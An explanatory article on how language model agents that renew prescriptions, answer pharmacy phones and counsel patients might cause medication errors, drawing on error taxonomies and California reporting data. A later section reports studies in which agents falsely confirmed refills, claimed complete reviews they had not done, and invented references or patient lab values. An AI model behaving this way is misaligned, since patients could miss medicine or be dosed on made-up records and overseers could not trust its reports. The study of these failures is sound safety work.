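# How language model agents can fail in pharmacy and medication administration

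## The path from prescription to patient, and where agents now act

A physician or another licensed prescriber chooses a drug, a pharmacist checks that choice and supplies the medicine, and a nurse, a relative or the patient then has to give or take it correctly. Pharmacies have long used software in this process, mostly to print labels and raise alerts. Language model agents now play a part too. These systems run on a large language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), converse in ordinary language, and take actions such as looking up a record or sending a prescription. In 2026, agents renew prescriptions and answer pharmacy phone lines, and developers have built language model systems that rewrite the directions on labels, check prescriptions for mistakes and counsel patients.

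People did each of these jobs before agents did, and much of their work was checking what someone else had done. An agent that takes over such a job can make the mistakes that are common in it, and can miss mistakes that a person would have caught. Either may lead to a medication error, which is a preventable event that may cause harm or inappropriate use when a medicine is prescribed, dispensed, given or taken.

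### One prescription, step by step

In an ordinary case, a 58-year-old woman has high blood pressure at two visits in a row, and her physician prescribes lisinopril, a common medicine for it. The prescription is for ninety 10 mg tablets, one a day, with three refills.

The physician has to choose the medicine, dose, frequency and duration, according to *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer on PSNet, the patient safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. For lisinopril, that means checking the patient's allergies, her other medicines and a blood test of her kidneys, which remove the drug from the body.

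Someone at the pharmacy then has to interpret the prescription. Electronic prescribing has removed the handwriting, but the physician's software may still send directions such as "1 tab PO QD", and the patient needs a label that reads "Take one tablet by mouth once a day". Clinicians also word directions in many ways. "Once a day", "daily" and "QD" mean the same thing, as Alan Portnoy, a clinical pharmacist at the drug database company First Databank, points out in Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI can make health system pharmacy faster, safer, smarter* (2026).

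Next comes the check before dispensing. US federal rules require one for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Under eCFR's *Prospective drug review*, the online text of that regulation, the review must screen for seven kinds of problem:

- two drugs of the same class that duplicate each other
- a disease that makes the drug unsuitable
- an interaction with another drug
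- an incorrect dosage
- a course that is too long or too short
- an allergy
- signs of abuse or misuse

The rule defines dosage as tablet strength times the quantity dispensed, divided by the number of days the supply should last. For this prescription, that is 10 mg × 90 ÷ 90, or 10 mg a day, an ordinary dose.

The pharmacist checks more than the arithmetic. Under one state regulation, reproduced by the legal publisher Justia, the review also covers the rationale for the drug and whether the directions are proper. If the pharmacist finds no problems, they release a bottle of ninety tablets labeled with the patient's name.

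At the counter the pharmacist offers to counsel her, and she may decline. If she accepts, the federal rule lets the pharmacist decide what to discuss from a list that includes side effects, self-monitoring, storage and missed doses. With lisinopril, a pharmacist would probably mention dizziness and a dry cough, and would warn her that swelling of the face or lips is an emergency. The pharmacist may also learn something the prescription did not show, such as that she takes an over-the-counter potassium supplement. States decide whether pharmacists must repeat the offer at each refill.

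Once she goes home, the checking mostly stops. In a hospital or nursing home, trained staff, usually nurses, give each dose. They follow the "five rights", which PSNet's *Pharmacist's Role in Medication Safety* (2019) lists as the correct patient, drug, dose, time and route. The primer adds that these are more complicated than they sound, since the right dose for one person depends on age, illness, allergies and many other factors. At home, the patient or a caregiver is responsible for all of this.

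Some accounts of the path end when the patient takes the medicine. The American Society for Health Care Risk Management's *Medication Safety Tip Sheet* (2025) also includes monitoring, and puts the whole process at a dozen or more steps. Monitoring lisinopril takes some blood pressure readings and, a few weeks in, another blood test for kidney function and potassium. The physician orders the test and adjusts the dose, and a pharmacist can help by measuring blood pressure at the pharmacy. But the test results go into the physician's files, and the pharmacy that supplies the next bottle often won't have them.

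### Refills, renewals and two kinds of record

The patient's prescription came with three refills. A refill is a further supply that the existing prescription allows, so the pharmacy can hand it over without asking anyone. The number on the label drops by one with each refill, according to Geisinger's guidance for its patients, *Get your questions answered about managing your prescription meds* (2026). The first bottle and three refills give her 360 tablets, a few days short of a year's supply.

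After that she needs a renewal, a new authorisation to continue a medicine whose prescription has run out. According to *Refill vs Renewal* (Gomez, 2026), a short guide for patients of a US Army hospital, the provider must evaluate the patient's condition and write a completely new prescription. Unlike a refill, which carries out a decision a clinician made months ago, a renewal requires a new decision about whether the drug and dose are still right.

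People often use "refill" and "renewal" interchangeably. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) is about a pilot in Utah in which an agent renews prescriptions. The state's own web page on the pilot, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, uses both words for the same thing. Readers should check which one is meant, because an agent that handles refills makes a much smaller decision than one that handles renewals.

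Practice is also looser than the Army hospital's description. In Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), David Nau, a professor of pharmacy at Ohio Northern University, says many patients learn that they have run out only when the pharmacy tells them, and the pharmacy then contacts the prescriber. Much of this communication is electronic. Surescripts, whose network links US pharmacies and prescribers, specifies two messages for it in *RxRenewal*: a request from the pharmacy and a response from the prescriber's software. In primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of these requests with only a limited look at recent tests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which acknowledges that precise national figures on the depth of such reviews are scarce.

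Pharmacists can extend some prescriptions on their own authority. In Utah, a pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The medicine must be on file at the pharmacy and must not be a controlled substance (a drug under special legal restrictions because of its potential for abuse). Such a refill is closer to a short renewal. Pharmacists can also renew prescriptions in Ontario, where the regulator, the Ontario College of Pharmacists, requires them to record their reasons and notify the original prescriber.

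Whoever renews the lisinopril has to judge whether this patient should still take it at this dose, and a great deal depends on which record is open on the screen. A fill record lists the medicines that pharmacies have dispensed to her. It would show lisinopril 10 mg, ninety tablets, on four dates. A health record is the clinician's record, with diagnoses, test results, notes and medicines. The Utah office's memorandum sets out what the health record may add:

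- creatinine, the blood test for kidney function
- the trend in her blood pressure
- a new diagnosis that she might not volunteer
- a reaction to a drug after a single dose
- a specialist's note that changes or stops a medicine

The last is the easiest to overlook. If a cardiologist stops her lisinopril in June, the fill record may still show a May supply and a prescription that looks active.

Health records have gaps too. The Utah office notes that by 2021 about 96% of non-federal acute care hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians in the US had certified electronic record systems, but that these systems often fail to exchange data. Portnoy saw this happen to a relative. Her physician had stopped two of her medicines, and the health system's record showed it, but she was admitted to a small hospital that the health system had recently bought and not yet moved onto its software. Clinicians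 there restarted both drugs. Portnoy caught the mistake, but the rehabilitation facility later restarted them again.

### Rule-based alerts and language model agents

Most of the software that monitors this path works by rules. A programmer or a drug database company writes a condition in advance, and the software displays a message when the data on a prescription meet it. The Medicaid review uses what the regulation calls "predetermined standards". According to the Texas Vendor Drug Program's *Prospective Drug Utilization Review*, the system that processes the insurance claim sends a message back to the dispensing pharmacist, which is particularly useful when a patient uses more than one pharmacy.

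Such a rule gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read it to see why it fired. But it covers only the cases its writer foresaw. If a technician enters the 40 mg tablet in place of the 10 mg one, the formula yields 40 mg a day, an ordinary dose for some patients, so a rule that checks only the usual range raises no alert. The software also can't ask the patient what her physician told her.

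A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce likely continuations of whatever text it receives. This lets it handle ordinary speech without a fixed list of phrasings, but on its own it produces only text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, which Sabel, Wingren and colleagues (2026) describe in *Medication counseling with large language models* as external functions, such as calls to another program. In a common design known as ReAct, for "reason and act", the model picks a tool, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next step.

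A patient might phone her pharmacy and say she is nearly out of her "pressure pills". A language model agent could match the phrase to a blood pressure medicine and call a function that looks up her prescriptions. If the function returns lisinopril 10 mg with no refills left, the model could call another function to send a renewal request to her physician or transfer her to the pharmacist. An older phone system would have asked her to press 2 and key in a prescription number. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) describes a similar phone service for health systems. Callers can book an appointment, request a refill and ask about parking without a transfer, though Amazon states that the agents give no clinical advice.

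An agent's abilities depend on its tools, and developers keep adding more. Landi (2026) reports in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* that OpenAI is working with CVS Health, Cigna and others to test agents that can navigate health record systems and insurers' portals.

Agents are flexible but less predictable, because a language model's output is probabilistic and can include hallucinations (statements that its sources do not support). Sabel and colleagues built an agent to advise on emergency contraception. Their table of contraindications (conditions that make a medicine unsuitable) lists "severe malabsorption disorder", but a customer is far more likely to mention coeliac disease. A language model can connect the two, while a simple word match would find nothing. However, when the model had to choose the search terms unaided, it sometimes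 took the first of several possible matches or supplied no term at all.

The researchers therefore added a function that returns the closest entries in the table, and instructed the agent to ask the customer whenever there is more than one. A second agent repeats the lookup with a stricter similarity threshold (0.8 instead of 0.6). The finished prototype combines a language model with fixed code, so the difference between an agent and a rule-based system often depends on which decisions the developers leave to the model.

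### The roles agents hold in 2026

The important difference for a patient is whether a system acts itself, by sending a prescription or placing an order, or advises a person who then decides. A system can go from advising to acting without any change to the model, for example when someone connects a tool that reviews prescriptions to a function that releases them.

Agents have the most authority when they renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows an agent from the health technology company Doctronic to renew medicines on its formulary, the list of drugs it may handle, which includes lisinopril, and to send the renewals to the patient's pharmacy. For the initial 250 patients, a physician first reviews each renewal.

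Phone agents also take actions, usually smaller ones. The Voice AI Assistant from the pharmacy software company Lumistry identifies eligible refills, submits the requests for processing, and tells callers whether a prescription is ready.

Systems that handle prescription directions usually advise pharmacy staff. Amazon Pharmacy's system, for example, turns the prescriber's wording into suggested label text, which staff can accept or correct.

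Language models also have an advisory role in prescription review, at least as pharmacists describe it. Osheba and colleagues, cited by Sabel and colleagues, have used them to verify prescriptions. Z. Kevin Lu of the University of South Carolina's College of Pharmacy told Managed Healthcare Executive that such tools are an extra layer of security and can catch wrong doses and risky interactions that a manual review might miss.

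Counselling is harder to place, because an agent that only advises may still reach the customer directly. The emergency contraception prototype from Åbo Akademi University in Finland asks a customer about the time since intercourse and about her illnesses, allergies and medicines, then tells her which pills she can take, if any. No pharmacist sees the advice first to correct it. Its developers recommend that a person monitor any such system when it is first used, and that the monitoring be reduced only as the system proves reliable.

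## What counts as a medication error, and what incident reports can show

Judging whether an agent does these jobs safely requires agreeing on what counts as a mistake and knowing how many mistakes pharmacists, physicians and patients already make. There is little evidence on how many they make.

A medication error is by definition preventable, but it may not harm anyone. An adverse drug event is harm from the use of a medicine, whether or not anyone made an error. A near miss is an error that someone catches before it reaches the patient.

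One event can be both an error and an adverse drug event. The *Semi-Annual Report* (2026) from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, analyses errors at California pharmacies. In one case, a pharmacy gave a man another customer's 15 mg dose of Mounjaro, a diabetes medicine, instead of his own 5 mg dose. He injected it and started vomiting.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a man with no recorded allergy takes amoxicillin for the first time and breaks out in hives. He has had an adverse drug event, but nobody made an error, because nobody could have prevented it.

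The answer changes if a hospital recorded the allergy last year in files the pharmacy can't see. The reaction was then preventable, so it counts as a medication error even if the pharmacist did everything properly. The definition depends on whether anyone could have prevented the event, not on who is to blame.

If a pharmacist opens a bottle at the counter to show the patient her tablets and sees lisinopril 40 mg instead of the prescribed 10 mg, this is a near miss. The classification is less clear if the patient takes the bottle home and notices the tablets' odd colour before swallowing any. The Ontario College of Pharmacists' *2025 AIMS Annual Data Report* separates incidents, which reached the patient, from near misses, which someone intercepted first, so the answer depends on whether "reached" means the patient's hands or her mouth. California law counts a mistake as an error once the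 drug has been handed over, so the bottle at home is an error there.

In the third case, an agent advises a physician to renew lisinopril for a patient whose cardiologist has stopped it. The physician reads the cardiologist's note and refuses. If the agent's advice counts as a step in prescribing, this is a near miss, like a trainee's draft order that a senior colleague rejects. One could also argue that the physician made the only prescribing decision, and it was correct. The first view is more useful for safety because the same advice might get through on a busier day. But physicians also reject sound advice, so someone has to check the advice itself before counting it as an error.

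### The NCC MERP index of harm

The standard scale for the outcome of a medication error has nine categories and comes from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), a US body. The Council saw the need for a common scale in 1996 and last revised it in 2022. The table shows, with invented examples, how a single mistake, 40 mg lisinopril tablets in a bottle labeled 10 mg, could fall into any of the nine categories.

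| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | The two strengths sit side by side in similar bottles |
| B | An error that did not reach the patient | The pharmacist notices at the final check |
| C | Reached the patient, no harm | She takes one tablet and feels nothing |
| D | Reached the patient, who needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or an intervention to prevent it | A nurse checks her blood pressure for a day, and it stays normal |
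| E | Temporary harm that required intervention | She becomes faint, and a clinic gives her fluids |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or prolonged one | She spends two nights in hospital with a kidney injury |
| G | Permanent harm | She falls, breaks a hip and never again walks unaided |
| H | Required an intervention to sustain life | Her heart stops, and paramedics restart it |
| I | Death | She dies |

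NCC MERP (2022) classes category A as no error, B to D as error without harm, E to H as error with harm, and I as death. Categories E to I require only that the error "may have contributed to" the outcome, so the rater doesn't have to prove the cause. Harm includes emotional and psychological impairment as well as physical injury. The Council added pain to the definition of harm in an earlier revision, according to NCC MERP's *Two Decades*. It also wrote a series of yes-or-no questions to help people choose the right category.

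The scale grades errors by what happened to the patient, not by how careless the mistake was, so a pharmacy with many category C errors may only have been lucky.

People also apply the scale inconsistently. One California pharmacy put a label for Xarelto 2.5 mg, a blood thinner, on a manufacturer's bottle of 20 mg tablets. The patient took one a day for 24 days while also taking a second blood thinner, and later reported a fall and a bruised arm. The pharmacy rated the event as moderate harm on a federal five-step scale, but as category D on the NCC MERP index, which means no harm. In another report, a pharmacy that had confused two forms of the antifungal amphotericin B chose "no harm" on the federal scale and category G, permanent harm, on the index.

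### Types of dispensing error

NCC MERP has a separate list for what kind of mistake occurred. NCC MERP's *Taxonomy of Medication Errors*, which dates from 2001, covers the whole path from prescription to patient. Its types include omitted doses, improper doses, the wrong drug, strength, dosage form, route, time or patient, and failures of monitoring. For pharmacies, a shorter list usually suffices. With the lisinopril prescription, the errors would look like this:

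- wrong drug: the bottle contains a different medicine
- wrong strength: it contains 40 mg tablets
- wrong quantity: it contains 30 tablets instead of 90
- wrong patient: the bag goes to another customer with the same surname
- wrong directions: the label reads "twice a day"
- omission: the pharmacy never fills the prescription, or leaves it out of the bag

These types can overlap. The man with the Mounjaro received another patient's medicine, which was also the wrong strength, and the Institute classified the error as wrong patient. Omissions are also hard to classify, because nothing reaches the patient. Some California pharmacies put missing supplies in categories A or B, as though the error had never reached the patient. The Institute considers this a mistake, since a patient who goes without something is affected by the error.

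Ontario's list is wider than the one above. Its leading categories for 2025 also include incorrect counselling and the disclosure of personal health information. That year, 2,358 pharmacies reported 11,614 events.

The type of an error also doesn't identify its cause. A label that wrongly reads "twice a day" could come from a typing slip, a misread abbreviation or an ambiguous prescription. Analysts therefore record the stage at which the error happened and the contributing factors separately from its type. The same categories give a starting list of errors to look for in agents.

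### California's mandatory reports

California's State Board of Pharmacy estimated that the state's pharmacies make 5 million errors a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Picking up a prescription?* (2023). Until recently the board had to estimate because pharmacies had no duty to report errors, as the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *California pharmacies are making millions of mistakes* explains.

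A California law passed in 2023 requires community pharmacies to report every medication error within 14 days of discovering it (Counsel Stack, *California § 4113.1*). Community pharmacies include any that dispense to outpatients, including mail-order and out-of-state pharmacies that serve Californians, but not prison pharmacies. California's Board of Pharmacy applied the requirement to errors that occur on or after 1 September 2025 and chose the Institute for Safe Medication Practices to receive the reports. To encourage honest reporting, the law keeps the reports confidential and forbids the Board from disciplining a pharmacy based on a report alone.

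California law defines a medication error more narrowly than usual, as any variation from the prescription that the prescriber did not authorise. According to the California State Board of Pharmacy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a variation that the pharmacy corrects before dispensing doesn't count, so the definition excludes near misses. It also leaves out most prescribing errors. If a physician orders the wrong dose and the pharmacy supplies exactly that dose, the pharmacy has nothing to report. It would also have nothing to report if an agent approved a renewal it should have refused and the pharmacy filled it as written.

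Between July and December 2025 the Institute received 9,653 reports from 2,536 pharmacies, fewer than half of the 5,361 that had registered. Another 1,351 pharmacies with active licences had not registered, although some of those may have closed.

The California State Board of Pharmacy's *Executive Officer Report* (2026) for January lists the five leading types:

| Type | Reports | Share of all reports |
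|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 2,357 | 24.4% |
| Wrong quantity | 2,148 | 22.3% |
| Wrong directions | 1,519 | 15.7% |
| Wrong drug | 1,498 | 15.5% |
| Wrong strength | 788 | 8.2% |

In 60% of wrong-patient errors, the mistake occurred at the point of sale or delivery, typically when staff picked the wrong bag from the shelf. The Institute recommends asking every customer for a full name and date of birth, and notes that some staff skip this because they think they know their patients by sight.

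Data entry was probably the largest single stage of error, at about a third of reports. The Institute says "more than two-thirds" of events arose when staff entered the prescription into the computer, and the Board repeated "about two-thirds" to its members. That share can't be right, because filling accounts for another 25.4% of reports and wrong-patient errors at the point of sale for almost 15%, which would bring the total above 100%. The percentage printed beside the Institute's claim is 36.2%, and the count beside that, 2,399, works out to 24.9%.

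Pharmacies classed 93.6% of the errors as harmless and 6.1% as causing mild harm. They reported 24 cases of moderate harm (the Institute's table has 224, but the total only adds up with 24), three of severe harm and six deaths. The Institute read the accounts of the six deaths and found that none described a patient dying. In one, a prescription was sold to the wrong person, who had not yet taken any of it. Two events appeared twice.

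Some of the harm was serious. In one error of omission, a pharmacist trying to follow the law withheld two seizure medicines because they misunderstood the rules on out-of-state prescriptions for controlled substances. The patient had seizures and went to the emergency department.

The published figures on causes cover only wrong-patient errors, though the Board's summary presents them as covering all errors. Pharmacies, which could choose several factors for each error, chose "human factors" in 50.3% of cases and failure to follow a policy or procedure in 41.2%. They chose training, the physical environment and workflow much less often. "Human factors" includes fatigue, workload, distraction and poor communication, so it does little to help anyone decide what to fix.

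From January to March 2026, 2,270 pharmacies reported 8,911 events, nearly as many as in the previous six months, according to the California State Board of Pharmacy's *Executive Officer Report* (2026) for June. Wrong quantity is now the most commonly reported error, followed by wrong patient, wrong drug and wrong directions. Incorrect number of refills has replaced wrong strength in fifth place. Pharmacies rated 94.7% of the errors as harmless, 5.1% as mild and 0.2% as moderate.

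### Why reports give no error rate

California's reporting programme was new in early 2026 and more pharmacies were registering, so the rise in reports does not show that pharmacies became more dangerous. The Board expects the number of reports to keep rising as more pharmacies register.

An error rate also needs a denominator, the number of prescriptions in which an error could have occurred. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *California Medication Error Reporting (CAMER)* (2025) describes data fields that include the drug, the type and stage of the error, the harm, and whether technology was involved, but not the total number of prescriptions the pharmacy dispensed. The field for the volume of work on the day of the error is optional.

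The lack of a denominator also limits the figures on causes. Of the 1,216 reports with an answer to a question about staffing, 83.3% described a day with regular staffing and 15.5% a day with fewer staff than usual. Without knowing how common short-staffed days are, we can't tell from these percentages whether errors are more likely on them. If pharmacies were short-staffed on only 5% of days, those days would have had about three times their share of errors.

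Pharmacies also under-report errors. More than half of the registered pharmacies sent no report in the first period, though few can have gone months without dispensing a wrong quantity or giving a bag to the wrong patient. At the early 2026 pace, pharmacies would send about 36,000 reports a year, or one for every 140 errors in the Board's old estimate. That estimate was rough, but it would have to be about 140 times too high for the reports to cover every error.

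Even an honest pharmacy can report only the errors that someone notices, and the 14-day reporting period starts only when the error is discovered. A customer who finds a stranger's name on a bag will usually call. The Xarelto error was discovered only when the caregiver asked about a refill. In another case, a pharmacy had mixed amoxicillin 500 mg and 875 mg tablets of the same colour in one vial, and the patient had taken some before realising. If a patient finishes such a vial without noticing, the error never appears in the data. Only 27 of the 9,653 reports concerned counselling, and one likely reason is that pharmacies rarely record what the pharmacist said.

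The ranking of error types includes only errors that someone noticed and reported, so wrong-patient errors may rank first partly because they are easy to spot.

### What studies with a denominator find

Researchers can get closer to a true error rate by comparing a sample of filled prescriptions with the original orders and counting both the errors and the prescriptions checked. The most recent pooled estimate comes from Um and colleagues' *Dispensing error rates in pharmacy* (2023), which included studies published since 2010 that had enough data to calculate a rate. The overall rate was 1.6% across 62 studies of community, hospital and other pharmacies, according to the summary in *The Dispensing Error Rate in an App-Based, Semaglutide-Supported Weight-Loss Service*.

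Error rates in individual studies ranged from 0 to 33%, largely because the studies counted different things. Forty-five divided errors by items or orders, seven by doses, and five by patients. If a pharmacy supplies 100 patients with five items each and makes one mistake for each of eight patients, its error rate is 1.6% per item but 8% per patient.

*Medication errors in community pharmacies*, a newer review of studies from 1995 to 2023, also found widely varying rates and attributes part of the variation to different definitions of an error. Dispensing errors are also poorly studied outside hospitals. Of the 24 studies in *Prevalence, contributing factors, and interventions to reduce medication errors*, a review of outpatient care, 19 measured prescribing errors and only three measured dispensing errors. The American Public Health Association said in a 2024 policy statement that the US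 lacks a clear understanding of how often these errors happen and what kinds occur.

Still, 1.6% is a reasonable working figure. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites rates that can exceed 1% in both community and hospital pharmacies for errors such as the wrong drug or strength. The figure also fits the Board's estimate of 5 million errors a year, which would imply about 310 million prescriptions, or a plausible eight for each Californian.

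### One pharmacy counted both ways

A hypothetical pharmacy illustrates how much the two methods can differ. It dispenses 300 prescriptions a day, six days a week, or 23,400 in a 13-week quarter.

A researcher checks 1,000 bottles awaiting collection and finds that 16 differ from the prescription, a rate of 1.6%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 2.6%. The best estimate for the quarter is about 370 errors.

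In the same quarter, the pharmacy sends the Institute four reports, the average in early 2026 for California pharmacies that sent any. Dividing those four reports by 23,400 prescriptions would give an error rate of 0.017%, more than ninety times too low.

Then a new manager arrives, improves the final check and urges staff to report everything. The next quarter, the researcher finds 12 errors in 1,000 bottles, for an estimated total of about 280, and the pharmacy submits 12 reports. Errors appear to have fallen by a quarter, though a drop from 16 to 12 could easily be chance, while reports have tripled. If the pharmacy had introduced an agent that quarter, the rise in reports would have made the agent look dangerous.

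A researcher who inspects bottles on the shelf also misses errors, such as a cashier handing the right bottle to the wrong person, an error that makes up about 15% of California's reports. A sample of 1,000 is far too small to find the rare errors that put people in hospital.

Reports can also explain how an error happened. In one case, a baby under a year old was prescribed 8 mg of enoxaparin, a blood thinner, in syringes that a pharmacy had to prepare specially. The outpatient pharmacist thought the hospital's inpatient pharmacy would prepare them. But the computer system had no product code for the special syringes, only for the ready-made 30 mg ones. Staff scanned a ready-made syringe, the code matched, and the baby received 30 mg.

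## Using human error categories to foresee agent errors

Pharmacies have decades of experience with human mistakes and very little with those of agents, so it is natural to predict how agents will fail from how people fail. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The danger lies mainly in the drugs and in the process that supplies them. Four times the intended dose of lisinopril can make a patient faint, whoever chose it.
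2. Agents now do some of the same tasks in that process, such as renewing prescriptions.
3. Agents will therefore make the same types of error as people.
4. They will also make each type about as often as people do.

Language model agents do pharmacy and medication administration tasks that involve dangerous drugs. It is reasonable to expect them to make the same types of error as people, but not to assume that they will make them at the same rates.

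### Why the types carry over and the rates do not

A prescription specifies a patient, a drug, a strength, directions, a quantity and a number of refills. A person or an agent can get any of these parts wrong, or fail to handle the prescription at all. The NCC MERP error types largely follow from these parts rather than from human psychology, so they should apply to agents too.

Early tests support using human error categories to foresee agent errors, because the models made mistakes that physicians and pharmacists also make. In case studies from *RxEval* (2026), which tested 16 language models on recommending medicines, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlooked an allergy or a current medicine that the patient's record plainly stated. The models also failed to infer from laboratory results that a patient's kidneys were impaired and to adjust the prescription.

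How often each type of error occurs depends on its causes, and these differ. People slip when they are tired, interrupted or short-staffed. Of 188 error reports that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices received from days with fewer staff than usual, 24.5% involved the wrong strength, compared with 8.2% of all reports. This is weak evidence because only about one report in eight answered the question on staffing, but a hurried technician could easily pick up the neighbouring bottle.

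An agent's error rate depends more on the wording of a request, the records it can see, and how much the patient says than on the length of a shift, because agents do not tire. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models as health agents for simulated patients, with tools for refills, appointments and messages to a physician. All ten did worst at judging urgency when the patient was sceptical, stoic or terse.

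Agents also take over only parts of a job. Many wrong-patient errors happen when staff hand over the wrong bag, which a phone agent cannot do. It can still open the wrong patient's record, which is how the error happened in 33 of the 235 Californian wrong-patient reports that specified how it happened. These figures do not show whether an agent will do this more or less often than a clerk.

Incident data also reflect the work of people who catch errors, and an agent may replace some of those people. One Californian pharmacy sent a care facility 100 mg tablets of Januvia, a diabetes medicine, instead of 25 mg, and a nurse noticed before the patient took any. In the Xarelto case, the caregiver had asked only about a refill. The pharmacist in charge discovered the mistake by asking what kind of bottle she had and then asking to see it. An agent could have answered the refill question correctly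 and still left the patient on the wrong strength.

Suppose technicians make 20 errors in 10,000 prescriptions and a pharmacist catches 18 of them, so two reach patients. If an agent makes only 10 errors in the same number of prescriptions but nobody checks its work, all 10 reach patients, five times as many as before. The pharmacy might even file fewer error reports, because the pharmacist who used to catch the errors no longer sees the prescriptions.

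### One flaw, many patients

A pharmacist who misreads a prescription usually affects one patient. An agent that misreads a particular wording may do so for every patient whose prescription contains it. If that wording occurs in 0.1% of prescriptions, 1,000 people could get the same error over a million renewals. A thousand human slips would vary, and California's reports suggest most would be harmless, but if the agent's repeated error is dangerous, all 1,000 people are at risk.

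Such a flaw is easy to miss in testing. In Utah's pilot, physicians review the renewals for the first 250 patients. If each patient has one renewal, there is only about a 22% chance that any of them contains the troublesome wording. For a 95% chance, physicians would have to review about 3,000 renewals, and they would still have to notice the error.

Ordinary software has the same weakness. A missing product code contributed to the baby's enoxaparin overdose, and it would have caused problems with the next such prescription too. Repetition also has an advantage, because once someone finds a flaw, developers can search the agent's logs for everyone affected and correct the flaw for all future patients. It is much harder to trace and correct errors that come from the habits of thousands of pharmacists.

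One flaw can produce errors that look different. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to find problems in the medicines of real patients in England. The model misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the angina medicine isosorbide mononitrate, in three cases. It treated the product as containing the blood thinner clopidogrel in one, as a calcium channel blocker in another, and as an opioid in the third. Searching the logs for any one of these errors would have missed the other two.

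The output also changed when the researchers ran the same record again. The model found a problem with a patient's medicines in about 37% of repeat runs when it had first found none, and in 96% when it had first found one. An agent therefore has the same weaknesses with every patient, but some of them cause errors only on some runs.

### Errors that fit no human category well

An agent may tell a patient that it has sent a refill request when it has not. The human categories cover the outcome as an omission, since no medicine arrives. But they don't cover the false confirmation, which gives the patient a reason not to call back until the tablets run out.

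In the tests by Vatanparvar and colleagues, the weakest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, frequently reported that refills had been submitted or appointments booked when no tool had run. The four strongest models never did this, but they made subtler mistakes. For example, some agents built on Claude models repeatedly told patients that an appointment was on 2 July when the tool had booked it for 3 July.

Customer service tests show how common false confirmations can be. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared what agents from eight model families told simulated customers with the database records. In the airline and retail tests, the agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of the tasks they failed, or about one in ten of all tasks. That share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length.

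In the telecoms test, where the customer could check the result, the figure was only 3% of failures. Advani cautions that a single test of this kind can't establish the cause. If the ability to check matters, this is a concern for pharmacies, because a caller usually can't see whether a request has reached her physician.

Stronger models still have this problem on longer tasks. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, none of them medical. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files. Claude Fable 5, one of the stronger models, falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs.

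These results are compatible with the strongest models' good record on refills. A refill takes one or two tool calls, which the agent either makes or does not. A review has many parts, so an agent can do some of them and report that it did them all. The closest equivalent in a pharmacy is an agent that reads half of a patient's medication history and says it has checked all of it.

Agents can also cite records and references that do not exist. The weakest models in the Amazon team's *PatientAgentBench* invented clinical trials and gave them false identifiers from PubMed, the database of medical papers. Among the user-reported agent failures in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% involved false accounts of what the agent had done and only 0.8% involved misrepresented references. But users can report only the failures they notice, and an invented reference is easier to overlook than a missing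 email.

An invented record is more dangerous than an invented paper because a dose may depend on the record. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked an agent for facts it could get only from a lookup tool, such as a patient's latest haemoglobin result, and made the tool return nothing usable. The agent, built on an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered dishonestly 14.1% of the time, making up either a value or a reason for withholding one.

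The agent's dishonesty depended almost entirely on how the tool failed. The agent always reported the failure when the tool returned an error message, but it was dishonest 45.3% of the time when the tool returned a success status with the value blanked out. It sometimes read missing data as "none". In a pharmacy, an allergy list that failed to load could become "no known allergies". Adding one sentence to the agent's instructions, requiring it to state whether the lookup had worked before answering, cut the overall rate of dishonesty to 0.87%.

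Agents may also repeat an action. If a pharmacy's system accepts a prescription but its reply never arrives, an agent that tries again may create a duplicate. Medical knowledge offers little protection against such errors. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 12 families as online physicians and scored their clinical decisions, communication and tool use separately. Several models that led on clinical decisions did poorly with tools, and the best model passed on all three in only 23.4% of cases.

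### Failure mode and effects analysis

Teams that cannot wait for incident data can use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list each step in a process, the ways it could go wrong, and the causes and effects of each failure. They then score each failure mode, commonly from 1 to 10, on how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect in time. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number and usually address the failure modes with the highest numbers first. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* describes the method as highly effective but resource-intensive and heavily reliant on expert judgement.

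Experience with human errors is a fair guide to how severe an agent's errors would be, because severity depends mostly on the drug and the patient. But the team has to make new estimates of how often an agent will make each error and how likely the error is to be caught.

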